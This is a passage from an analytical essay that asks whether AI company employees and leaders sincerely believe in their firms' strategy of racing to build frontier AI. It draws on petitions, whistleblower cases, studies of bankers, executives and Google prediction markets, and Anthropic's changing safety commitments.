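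Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was back on track once he was reinstated. The threat to leave was also less drastic than it sounded. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, but few employees wanted to work there, and some admitted to using the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's summary of Business Insider reporting, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

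Almost every kind of employee had a reason to sign the letter. Believers in Altman's leadership would have signed, as would people who had no view of the mission but had shares to sell. Someone who agreed with the board might have signed to avoid being one of the last 45 holdouts. Others may have thought that the board handled the dismissal badly. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but very weak evidence about what they thought of the strategy.

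Many apparently worried employees signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, but their signatures are weak evidence about doubts that people are afraid to voice, because employees take little risk by signing a petition their bosses have signed. The petition had more than 1,200 signatures by the time Axios' *AI's manifesto war* appeared, and Fortune (2026) later counted over 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI group, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the text.

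The petition is also compatible with the strategy, because it did not ask any company to stop alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Someone could believe this and still want OpenAI to keep going until there is an agreement.

Even 1,300 people are a small minority, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been indifferent or never seen the petition. Still, the contrast with 2023 is suggestive. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed within days when their chief executive and share sale were at risk, while a much smaller proportion of the industry signed a petition about the future of humanity.

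More than two dozen people spoke anonymously to Mills (2026) about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

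This is closer to doubt about the strategy than anything in the petition, because someone who wants all training to stop can hardly want their employer to keep building the most advanced AI. But the two dozen people who agreed to talk to a reporter are not a random sample, and some of them worked outside the companies. Their accounts show that serious opposition exists among staff and that people argue about it internally, but not what share of staff are opposed. Staff concern is not new. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar worries from a report that the US government had commissioned.

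### The people who leave

Former employees are probably freer to speak than current staff, but companies can give them financial reasons to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox described hundreds of pages of leaked documents showing how OpenAI had pressured departing staff to sign very restrictive agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information about it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

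Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit terms when he left in 2024. He expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and let him keep the shares. His refusal is still strong evidence of what he believed, because he made it when he expected to lose the shares.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and so gave up all his shares there, because staff receive their first shares after six. A person who cared mainly about money would have waited the two extra months. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier resigned from other companies over safety had worked there for years, and presumably already had their shares. They may have been just as sincere, but they gave up less money, so outsiders can infer less from their resignations. Coxon still had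 OpenAI shares, which made it easier for him to afford to leave.

Such agreements also make friendly farewells hard to interpret. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". In a forum discussion, *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one participant thought such messages uninformative because people leaving a company have reasons to say nice things. Another replied that Sutskever could have said something nice without mentioning safety. Jan Leike, who led safety research with him, left the same week and publicly criticised the company, so criticism was also an option.

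People who leave a company are an unrepresentative sample of its staff, even if they all speak freely. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 250 of them doubt the strategy. In one year, 50 doubters leave because of their doubts, and 30 other employees leave for better offers or family reasons. Doubters make up 63% of the leavers but 25% of the original staff. If one in ten of the doubters who left speaks out, and nobody else has any reason to, the public hears from five people, all of them critics. An outsider might wrongly conclude that almost every informed person rejects the strategy, or that only five people in 1,000 do.

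The OpenAI employee who described colleagues' indifference said that most people who had left the company over extinction risk did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about that risk. Another participant thought these departures had much the same effect as screening out worried people.

More insiders now raise concerns anonymously. AIWI has documented 22 whistleblower cases at AI and technology companies. Sixteen are anonymous, and all of those date from between March 2025 and February 2026. More insiders may have doubts, or those with doubts may have become more afraid to identify themselves. Journalists may also have become more interested in their concerns.

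### Asking the staff

A survey could avoid many of these problems, but there seems to be no public survey of a representative sample of staff at frontier AI companies. AIWI has worked with Coventry University on an anonymous questionnaire for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns, how their companies handle those concerns and what stops people from speaking up. Every question is optional, including the one about who their employer is. The results will not show how many employees believe in their company's strategy, because people with concerns are more likely to answer and someone can have serious safety concerns while still supporting the strategy.

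Staff might not trust a survey's promise of anonymity. Pollsters sometimes address this with a list experiment. A random half of the staff would see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half would do the same with those four plus a fifth, such as "The world would be better off if this company did not build frontier AI". If the first half agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 40% of the staff would agree with the fifth, yet no individual would have revealed a view. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way. A survey of that size could not detect a small change from one year to the next, but it could distinguish a company with a handful of silent doubters from one where they are close to a majority.

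## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A list experiment could show how many employees privately reject their company's strategy, but not why the others accept it. Employees whose stake in the company had shaped their belief would answer as honestly as those who believed for other reasons. Telling these two groups apart takes evidence about what people do and how their beliefs have changed.

An investigator can compare what people say in private with what they say in public, look at what they do with their own money, and see whether their answers change when they are paid for accuracy. These tests can expose cynics by giving them an opportunity or a reason to act on what they really think, but they can't expose motivated believers, who do believe what they say. To learn whether a stake shaped a belief, the investigator has to check whether the belief came first, and what people do when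 their stated reasons and their firm's interest call for different actions.

| Evidence | Cynicism | Motivated belief | Unmotivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Contradict public ones | Agree with public ones | Agree with public ones |
| Own money | Goes against the public claim | Goes with the claim | Goes with the claim |
| Answers when accuracy pays | Change | Stay much the same | Stay much the same |
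| Timing | No clear pattern | Belief appears or hardens as the stake grows | Belief comes first and doesn't follow the stake |
| Conduct when reasons and interest diverge | Follows the interest | Mostly follows the interest, with sincere new reasons | Follows the reasons |

### Private statements

Cynics who have to plan together usually need to tell each other the truth, and some of them write it down. Private documents eventually exposed the tobacco companies and supplied much of the evidence against Exxon.

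Agreement between private and public statements is weaker evidence of sincerity than a contradiction between them is of cynicism. Executives know that a court can obtain their email, and they may also want to persuade the people they write to privately. A chief executive who secretly thought the company made the world more dangerous would have to hide this from safety-minded staff, so a company-wide memo would be little better as evidence than a press release. A message to a co-founder or a spouse would be better evidence, especially if it was written before anyone expected outsiders to read it. It would also have to be about the strategy, not only about the danger of AI.

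Contradictions can mislead too. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawsuits turned up emails in which bank staff called the mortgage investments they worked on garbage. The evidence in a suit against Deutsche Bank included a trader's 2005 parody of the song "Ice Ice Baby", with a line about carrying on "even if the housing bubble looms". Lawyers look for the most damaging messages they can find, and the people who wrote them may not have been typical, so these messages alone don't show that Wall Street saw the crash coming.

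### Bankers' own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked instead at what managers in securitization did with their own homes. Securitization is the business of bundling mortgages together and selling investors a claim on the repayments. It helped to inflate American house prices, which doubled across 20 large metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. Managers who knew that a crash was coming had a strong reason to protect themselves, whatever they told their customers.

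The researchers randomly sampled names from the register of the industry's largest conference in early 2006, and added people from the firms most involved in the crisis, until they had public property records for 400 managers. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, who understood how to price the investments but were not top executives. The researchers compared the managers with two groups, the first being 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had less reason to know about mortgages. The second group was 400 lawyers outside property law, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

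If the managers foresaw the crash, they might have sold homes before it came. They didn't. In 2005, for example, they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. Selling at the right moment is hard, though, and moving out of a family home is a nuisance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also asked whether the managers had at least avoided buying more property. This table shows how many second homes they bought, or moves they made to a more expensive house, per 100 homeowners:

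| Year | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more homes than the analysts or the lawyers in every year of the boom. Adjusted for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts in 2005 was about 7 purchases per 100 homeowners, too large to be explained by chance. The gap with the lawyers was about 4, which could have been chance. The managers were especially keen buyers in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York, although that comparison rests on few people.

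The researchers also compared each person's property returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. All three groups lost by trading, and trading reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was again smaller and not statistically significant.

### Do people buy homes for other reasons?

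A manager who expected prices to fall might still have wanted a bigger house for a growing family, and might have just received the bonus to pay for it. Cheng and colleagues therefore left first homes out of their main comparison and chose analysts, who had also been doing well, as one of the control groups. But among those who bought homes, the managers' average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% higher for the analysts.

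But the managers' incomes depended on housing. If they had expected a crash, they should have expected their bonuses to disappear too, and bought cheaper homes relative to their pay. Instead, the average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. They were also more likely than either comparison group to sell homes in 2007 and 2008 that they had bought during the boom, though job losses seem to explain much of the difference. Someone who knowingly overpays for a house to live in would presumably plan to stay longer. Compared with the analysts' second homes, the managers' were more often flats and no farther away, so some may have been investments to rent out.

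The managers' typical loan was close to 80% of the home's price, as it was for the other groups, and they did not favour states where lenders have trouble recovering unpaid debts. This suggests they were not trying to pass the risk to lenders by borrowing nearly the whole price and walking away if the home lost value. Some managers may have bet against housing through other investments, which the researchers couldn't see, but that was difficult and expensive at the time.

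The study is good evidence that most of these managers were not cynics about the housing market. It is weaker evidence of what they thought about subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that many of them were packaging, because the managers were not subprime borrowers themselves. A manager could have known that particular loans were bad without expecting prices to fall across the country. The average also doesn't rule out a minority who foresaw the crash. If one manager in ten had done so and bought nothing in 2005, the rest would have needed to buy only slightly more, at 13.4 purchases per 100 homeowners, to produce the same average. The people who wrote the damning emails may have been in such a minority.

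The managers' purchases also don't show why they failed to foresee the crash. In a working-paper version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) state that their tests do not distinguish between the possible reasons. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse with their own property than managers who bought them, and people at firms whose shares collapsed in the crisis did worse than people at firms that survived it well. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because these people had the most to gain from believing in housing. But optimists may also have been more likely to take those jobs, and many people with no stake in mortgages failed to see the crash coming.

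### Executives who keep their options

Economists have used a similar test on chief executives. Many receive options, which are rights to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. The options usually last ten years, and the executive can normally use all of them after four. Since an executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, it is prudent to use the options fairly early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. An option to buy at $100 is worth $40 today if the shares trade at $140, but a 30% fall in the share price would make it worthless.

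In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), Malmendier and Tate call chief executives overconfident if they kept an option into its final year when the share price was already at least 40% above the exercise price. About 20% of chief executives qualified in data from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% in later data, when companies paid executives more in options. A cynic who praised the company without believing in it should have cashed in the option long before its final year.

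These executives might have known something good about the company that investors did not, in which case waiting should have been profitable. But Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied 477 large American firms and found that executives who held on too long earned no significantly better return, on average, than the stock market. These executives also ran their companies as if they believed their own optimism, investing more freely when the company had cash, apparently because they thought its shares were too cheap to sell to raise money.

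Executives may also hold options to put off a tax bill, because they have insured themselves against a fall in the price, or because their board forbids them to sell (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020, *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*). Kaplan and colleagues compared the option measure with detailed personality assessments of 67 people who later became chief executives of public companies. The nine who had held options too long scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, among other things, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. Nine is a very small group, but the assessors did not know that anyone would use their ratings this way.

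Overconfidence need not come from motivated reasoning. Boards may choose chief executives partly for their optimism, in which case selection would explain the result without pay having affected anyone's judgement.

### Why AI company shares show less

Holding shares shows only that an AI employee expects her company to make money, not that she believes in its strategy. She could think that the company will become hugely profitable and also that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

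You can't even tell from her shares how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose she has $1 million to invest. If there is no catastrophe, the company's shares will double in value and a broad stock-market fund will gain 20%, but a catastrophe would make both worthless.

| Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Expected value of company shares | Expected value of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.98 million | $1.19 million |
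| 20% | $1.60 million | $0.96 million |
| 50% | $1.00 million | $0.60 million |

The company's shares are the better investment in every row. A pessimist might prefer to spend the money now, but if she invests it, she should choose as if the catastrophe will not happen, because her choice makes no difference if it does. The housing managers, by contrast, would have survived a crash in prices, but they would have been in debt and wished they had sold.

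No investment tests belief in the strategy either. The strategy is right if the world is safer with the company than it would have been without it, but no investment pays out on that condition. Company shares pay according to profits, which could be just as high if the company had made everyone less safe.

Selling shares is equally hard to interpret, since someone who believes in the company may sell to buy a house, pay tax or give to charity. An employee may also keep shares because selling them can look disloyal to bosses and coworkers, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes. Many of Anthropic's staff are keeping theirs for now because the company limits how soon they can sell. An employee who gives up shares to criticise the company reveals more about their motives, because greed can't explain the choice.

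### Bets inside Google

A company can also test what its staff believe by letting them bet. Between 2005 and 2007, Google ran what was probably the largest such experiment at the time. Employees traded contracts in internal prediction markets on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail. Each contract paid one "Gooble", a unit of play money, if a certain outcome happened and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.46 implied a 46% chance. Every quarter, employees exchanged their Goobles for tickets in a raffle with prizes worth $10,000 in total, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

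Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed about 70,000 prediction-market trades by 1,463 Google employees. Prices were fairly accurate overall, but outcomes good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. In questions with only two answers, the better one for Google traded at 46% on average but came true only about 20% of the time, weighting questions by their number of trades. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Google's share price more than tripled over the period. Employees were too optimistic only about matters they controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and not about demand for Google's products or outside events.

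If the staff had been cynics who promised to meet deadlines they privately expected to miss, they should have bet against those deadlines and won. Some did bet against official goals. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes a company meeting at which a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters to fill an important post. Employees had bet heavily on failure, and the executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google then changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter. But the bets on most internal projects were too optimistic, which suggests that much of the optimism was sincere.

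However, bets can be insincere too. Managers could see the market prices on the home page of Google's internal website, so employees had a reason to bet that their own projects would succeed. People working on a project, and their friends, bet more optimistically on it than others did. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not tell whether these employees were overconfident or trying to impress their bosses, and a share of a $10,000 raffle is a weak incentive to bet honestly if doing so might annoy one's manager. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) adds that an employee who knows something bad about the company may keep it to herself. A company that wanted to use bets to test sincerity should therefore hide who made them and offer larger prizes.

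Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied prediction markets at two other companies. Ford's employees were too optimistic about how customers would respond to new car features. Koch Industries, which makes basic materials, asked its staff about outside matters such as commodity prices and elections, and they showed no general optimism. Koch hand-picked its traders, so the difference may partly reflect who took part, but it supports the idea that people are most optimistic about their own group's work.

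Staff at an AI company could bet on whether its next model will pass a safety test, but not on whether the company makes the world safer, because nobody could ever determine who had won. A bet that humanity will go extinct wouldn't work either, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

### Paying for correct answers

Political scientists have used payments to test whether people mean what they tell pollsters. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to questions of fact as well as opinion. For example, Republicans tend to overestimate inflation and unemployment when a Democrat is president, and Democrats do the same under a Republican. They might believe these answers, or they might give them only to show support for their party.

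Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In the first, everyone answered factual questions, but some people were also entered in a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning. The gap between the parties' answers was about 55% smaller among those people. In the second experiment, paying people for correct answers reduced the gap by 60%. When people were also paid for admitting that they did not know, the gap was 80% smaller than among people who were paid nothing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*.

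The second payment matters because someone who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by giving the one that favors their party. Bullock and colleagues concluded that many people are aware that they don't know the answer. The partisan answers these people give resemble the stock reasons an indifferent employee offers when a friend asks why the company exists. They are not quite lies, and "cynicism" is too strong a word for them.

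Prior and Sood found that paying people for correct answers also cut partisan differences over the state of the economy by about half, and that stressing the importance of accuracy worked about as well. People apparently use questions about unemployment to say what they think of the president, unless someone asks them to be accurate. A supporter's casual defence of an AI company may therefore be a poor guide to what they would say if they thought hard about it.

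By contrast, a larger prize for accuracy did not clearly reduce the debaters' bias, which suggests that they believed what they said. If a gap between people's stated views disappears when they are paid to be accurate, it mostly came from people saying things they didn't believe. Any gap that remains reflects real beliefs, which can come from honest disagreement, motivated reasoning or both.

The payment has to be large enough to discourage people from misreporting their beliefs. Under the scoring rule that the debaters faced, exaggerating a belief lowers the chance of winning by the square of the exaggeration. Suppose an executive privately thought there was a 60% chance that a rival would copy one of the company's safety practices, but reported 95%. The exaggeration of 0.35 would cut the chance of winning by 0.35², or about 12 percentage points. With a $100 prize, that would cost the executive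 about $12 on average. Someone with $50 million in shares would gladly pay that if there were any risk of the answer getting out. The test therefore works better for ordinary staff who answer anonymously than for famous leaders.

### Which came first, the belief or the stake?

Money can't have caused a belief that someone held before any prospect of the money. The experiments in which people learned their role either before or after reading the evidence used the same logic. Outside the laboratory, an investigator can look for emails, blog posts or talks from before a person joined or founded an AI company.

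An early statement is evidence only about the claim the person made, so an old warning about AI does not show that the person already wanted to build it. People can also have something to gain from a belief long before anyone offers them a job. For example, a student whose friends all worry about AI may gain their respect by worrying too.

A stake can also sustain a belief that it did not create, so an employee's estimates from several dates would be more useful than an estimate from one. If her confidence rose mainly when her shares gained value, and not when relevant evidence appeared, the stake has probably affected her confidence.

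When Google's share price rose by 2%, the price of good outcomes in its internal prediction markets rose by 3 to 4 percentage points relative to its normal level. Employees can learn almost nothing from a slightly higher share price about whether a project will finish on time. But the effect disappeared within about a day, although the employees were still richer, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to passing moods. New employees were also more optimistic than longer-serving ones, the opposite of what one would expect if optimism grew with years of loyalty and accumulated shares. However, most of the newcomers had come straight from university and may have mistaken ambitious targets for forecasts.

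The best evidence would come from people who held the same belief and then, by accident, ended up with different stakes. For example, two researchers might both have thought in 2021 that a company had a 60% chance of making AI safer, and both accepted jobs there, but one could not get a visa and went to a university instead. If a hundred such pairs existed, and the employees now averaged 85% while the academics still averaged 60%, selection could not explain the difference, though what the employees had learned at work still could.

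### When the reasons and the interest diverge

An AI company's stated reasons and its commercial interest usually support the same actions. A company that says it must stay ahead of a reckless rival will build better models, and so will a company that only wants to make money. An observer can't infer motive from such conduct, even over many years, but can learn about it from what the company does when its stated reason weakens and its commercial interest stays as strong.

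Suppose the reckless rival adopts every safeguard the company has asked for and offers a joint slowdown that inspectors can verify. Leaders who had been racing because of the rival's recklessness should now be willing to slow down. If they carry on and say the real danger was always some other competitor, they may never have believed the first reason, or they may have come to believe the second sincerely because they needed a new one. Either way, the first reason was probably not what kept them racing. This test can count against unmotivated belief, but it can't do much to distinguish a cynic from a motivated believer, a distinction that private statements can help make.

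A long run of convenient changes of mind is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a single one, which may have a good reason behind it. For example, if an unmotivated leader would side with the company's interest in 60% of close decisions and a motivated leader in 90%, a single decision in the company's favour is only 1.5 times as likely from the motivated leader. Eight in a row are about 26 times as likely, because the chance is 43% for the motivated leader and less than 2% for the unmotivated one.

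That calculation depends heavily on the 60%. If the company's interest coincided with good policy in 80% of the decisions, an unmotivated leader would produce the same run about 17% of the time, and a motivated leader would be only 2.6 times as likely to do so. Defenders of the strategy have a principled reason to prefer the higher number, because they think a careful company has to succeed commercially to influence its rivals, and therefore that most things that help the company also help the world. As with the studies of people who read the same evidence differently, a leader with unusual starting beliefs might also weigh every new fact fairly and still keep reaching convenient conclusions.

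The best cases are therefore decisions that a company can't excuse by saying it needs to succeed. For example, a company might find that a profitable product has failed one of its own safety tests, or that a safety method it invented would be just as useful to its competitors. Publishing the result or sharing the method would mean giving up some commercial advantage, but it would be consistent with the company's stated reasons for its strategy. Even then, a reputation for caution can be worth more than what the company gives up, so the size of the sacrifice matters.

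An investigator also has to count decisions that went against the company's interest, and should choose which decisions to count before knowing how they turned out. Otherwise critics can compile a damning list of reversals from any company's history, and admirers a list of sacrifices. Critics' motives can be tested too. If a company does what they asked and they immediately find a new reason to condemn it, their original complaint may not have been their real reason.

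### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how to combine evidence from different tests. The investigator starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In this example with invented numbers, an investigator studies a leader who publicly warns about AI. The investigator starts by giving cynicism a probability of 0.3, motivated belief 0.4 and unmotivated belief 0.3, then finds a private memo in which the leader gives the same warnings. A cynic would have only a 0.1 chance of leaving such a memo, while either kind of believer would have a 0.6 chance. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance, then dividing by the sum of the products, gives new probabilities of about 0.07, 0.53 and 0.40. Later the company makes several policy changes that all favour its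 own interests. The investigator thinks this had a 0.8 chance of happening if the leader is a cynic, 0.7 if the leader is a motivated believer and 0.3 if the leader is an unmotivated one. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.10, 0.68 and 0.22.

| | Cynic | Motivated believer | Unmotivated believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After the memo | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
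| After the policy changes | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The memo nearly rules out cynicism, but motivated belief is still a third more likely than unmotivated belief, as it was at the start. Ten more sincere memos would not change that ratio. The policy changes raise it to about three to one and slightly raise the probability of cynicism.

The evidence would have favoured the leader if at least one of the changes had gone against the company's interest. The chance of that was 0.2 under cynicism, 0.3 under motivated belief and 0.7 under unmotivated belief, so the final probabilities would have been 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62 respectively.

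People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about why the leader supports the strategy. A defender of the company might say that an unmotivated leader would have made the same policy changes with a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.3, because circumstances required them. The final probability of unmotivated belief would then be 0.36 instead of 0.22, and that of motivated belief would be 0.56. The investigator can also count the same evidence twice, for example by treating five policy changes that follow from one decision to compete harder as five pieces of evidence when they should count as roughly one.

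## What the record shows about AI company leaders

Lawsuits, leaks and old interviews give good evidence that several heads of AI companies really fear AI, but much less evidence of why each man thinks his own company should build it. Most of the documents concern Amodei and Altman, so conclusions about the other leaders rest largely on those leaders' public statements.

### Amodei's fear of AI

Amodei worried about the dangers of AI before he had a stake in Anthropic. On 27 October 2013 he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion, recorded in 62 pages, of how to prevent a disaster from superintelligence. In July 2017, when he and Paul Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Alexander cites both conversations as evidence that Amodei's later warnings are not a sales technique.

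His behaviour at OpenAI fits what he said. The Information interviewed investors, staff and former staff for an August 2026 report, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Those interviewed recalled that he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He refused to visit China because he thought he might be kidnapped. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near that level, so the episode doesn't show that he forecasts well, but a cynic would hardly have delayed money his employer needed over a danger he had invented.

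When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, these people believe in the danger and understate it in public, whereas critics accuse the companies of inventing it.

Amodei's own estimates give some support to this. In a 2022 internal memo he reportedly gave a 20% to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. His usual public figure is 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. According to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, he accepted in a June 2026 Bloomberg film that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing, and said that "25% is too high" and that Anthropic was trying to make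 the risk much lower. The memo and the public figure describe slightly different outcomes, so the gap between them may mean nothing.

Amodei was vaguer in September 2026, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon's criticism was really aimed at Anthropic. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". Few viewers would have guessed that he meant a chance anywhere near one in four. Yet in the same month he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and that "we need to slow down". Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave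 him a reason to sound reassuring, but he did not do so consistently.

The company's share-sale documents listed the end of humanity among the risks to investors, according to a headline in *Dario Amodei*, Fortune's index of stories about him. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so this is weak evidence of what anyone at the company fears.

### When did he come to believe in the strategy?

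In his early statements, Amodei talked about the danger but did not say that a careful company should lead the field. In 2017 he proposed cooperation as the remedy for an arms race, and said he hoped that organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate as their number grew. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to work out how. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

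Amodei also helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he was advancing the technology while warning about it. He then left to found Anthropic. In October 2026 he wrote that the "race to the top" works far better when the company attempting it is at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". By his own account, he became surer that Anthropic should be at the frontier while he was leading it. This timing is consistent with his stake having affected his judgement, but also with his having learned from experience, since he could not have watched rivals respond to Anthropic before it existed.

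Money is unlikely to be the whole motive. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, which counts against simple greed if they keep it. According to people who were there, when a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits for medicine, of the kind Microsoft and Facebook had once run, Amodei immediately refused because he considered the matter more existential this time. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

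He also has personal reasons to want AI to succeed. When critics called him a "doomer" in 2025, he pointed out that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat a few years later. Fortune (2025) noted that his hopes for technology had much in common with those of the accelerationists who attack him. Losing a parent in this way may lead someone to overrate the case for speed, a bias that a search for financial motives alone would miss.

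Cynicism about the danger therefore does not explain Amodei's conduct well. His statements can't show whether he would still believe in Anthropic if he did not run it, and Anthropic's decisions are better evidence on that question.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. It then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without speeding it up. By 2026 it had come to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh joined the company only in October 2024, so he knows the earliest stage second-hand, but other evidence supports his account. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

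Some employees and outsiders understood Anthropic to have promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Others reply that the company never promised this and that people in AI safety heard what they wanted to hear. If so, Anthropic broke no promise, but the impression helped it recruit people who worried about AI.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make the next one safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause even if competitors continued. Co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the change by saying that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

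Anthropic could have given Kaplan's reason just as easily in 2023, when it already had competitors. The main change was that Anthropic was closer to having to sacrifice something to keep its promise. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because people find a good argument against an inconvenient commitment much more persuasive when they are about to have to act on it. But Anthropic may also have hoped in 2023 that governments would turn such promises into rules for everyone, and by 2026 they had not. A promise to stop alone makes more sense as an example to others than as a permanent policy. Knowing whether anyone at Anthropic raised Kaplan's objection in 2023, and how the leaders replied, would help decide between these explanations.

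Zarkesh gives a smaller example of what he thinks was a safety policy giving way to competition. Anthropic had decided to stop offering business customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, then reversed the decision. He was most disturbed by how strong a case people had to make for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

In November 2026 an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). That month Amodei delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, which it did not, a company working at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would still advance 1.77 times as fast as before. The delay is a real sacrifice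 for a company in a close race, but it offsets only a small part of the acceleration.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay posted under the name CA23 (2026), tries to infer the company's plan from its conduct. CA23 thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do safety research before going further. On this reading, racing now is not hypocritical, because the plan is to slow down later. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for that research. For now, the plan also recommends exactly what a company interested only in profit would do. Its first real test will come if Anthropic is clearly ahead and has to decide whether to stop.

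### What caution has cost

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, made a nine-item case against Anthropic. The items include $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weakened pause commitment. They also include a separate safety framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Calvin also quoted an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

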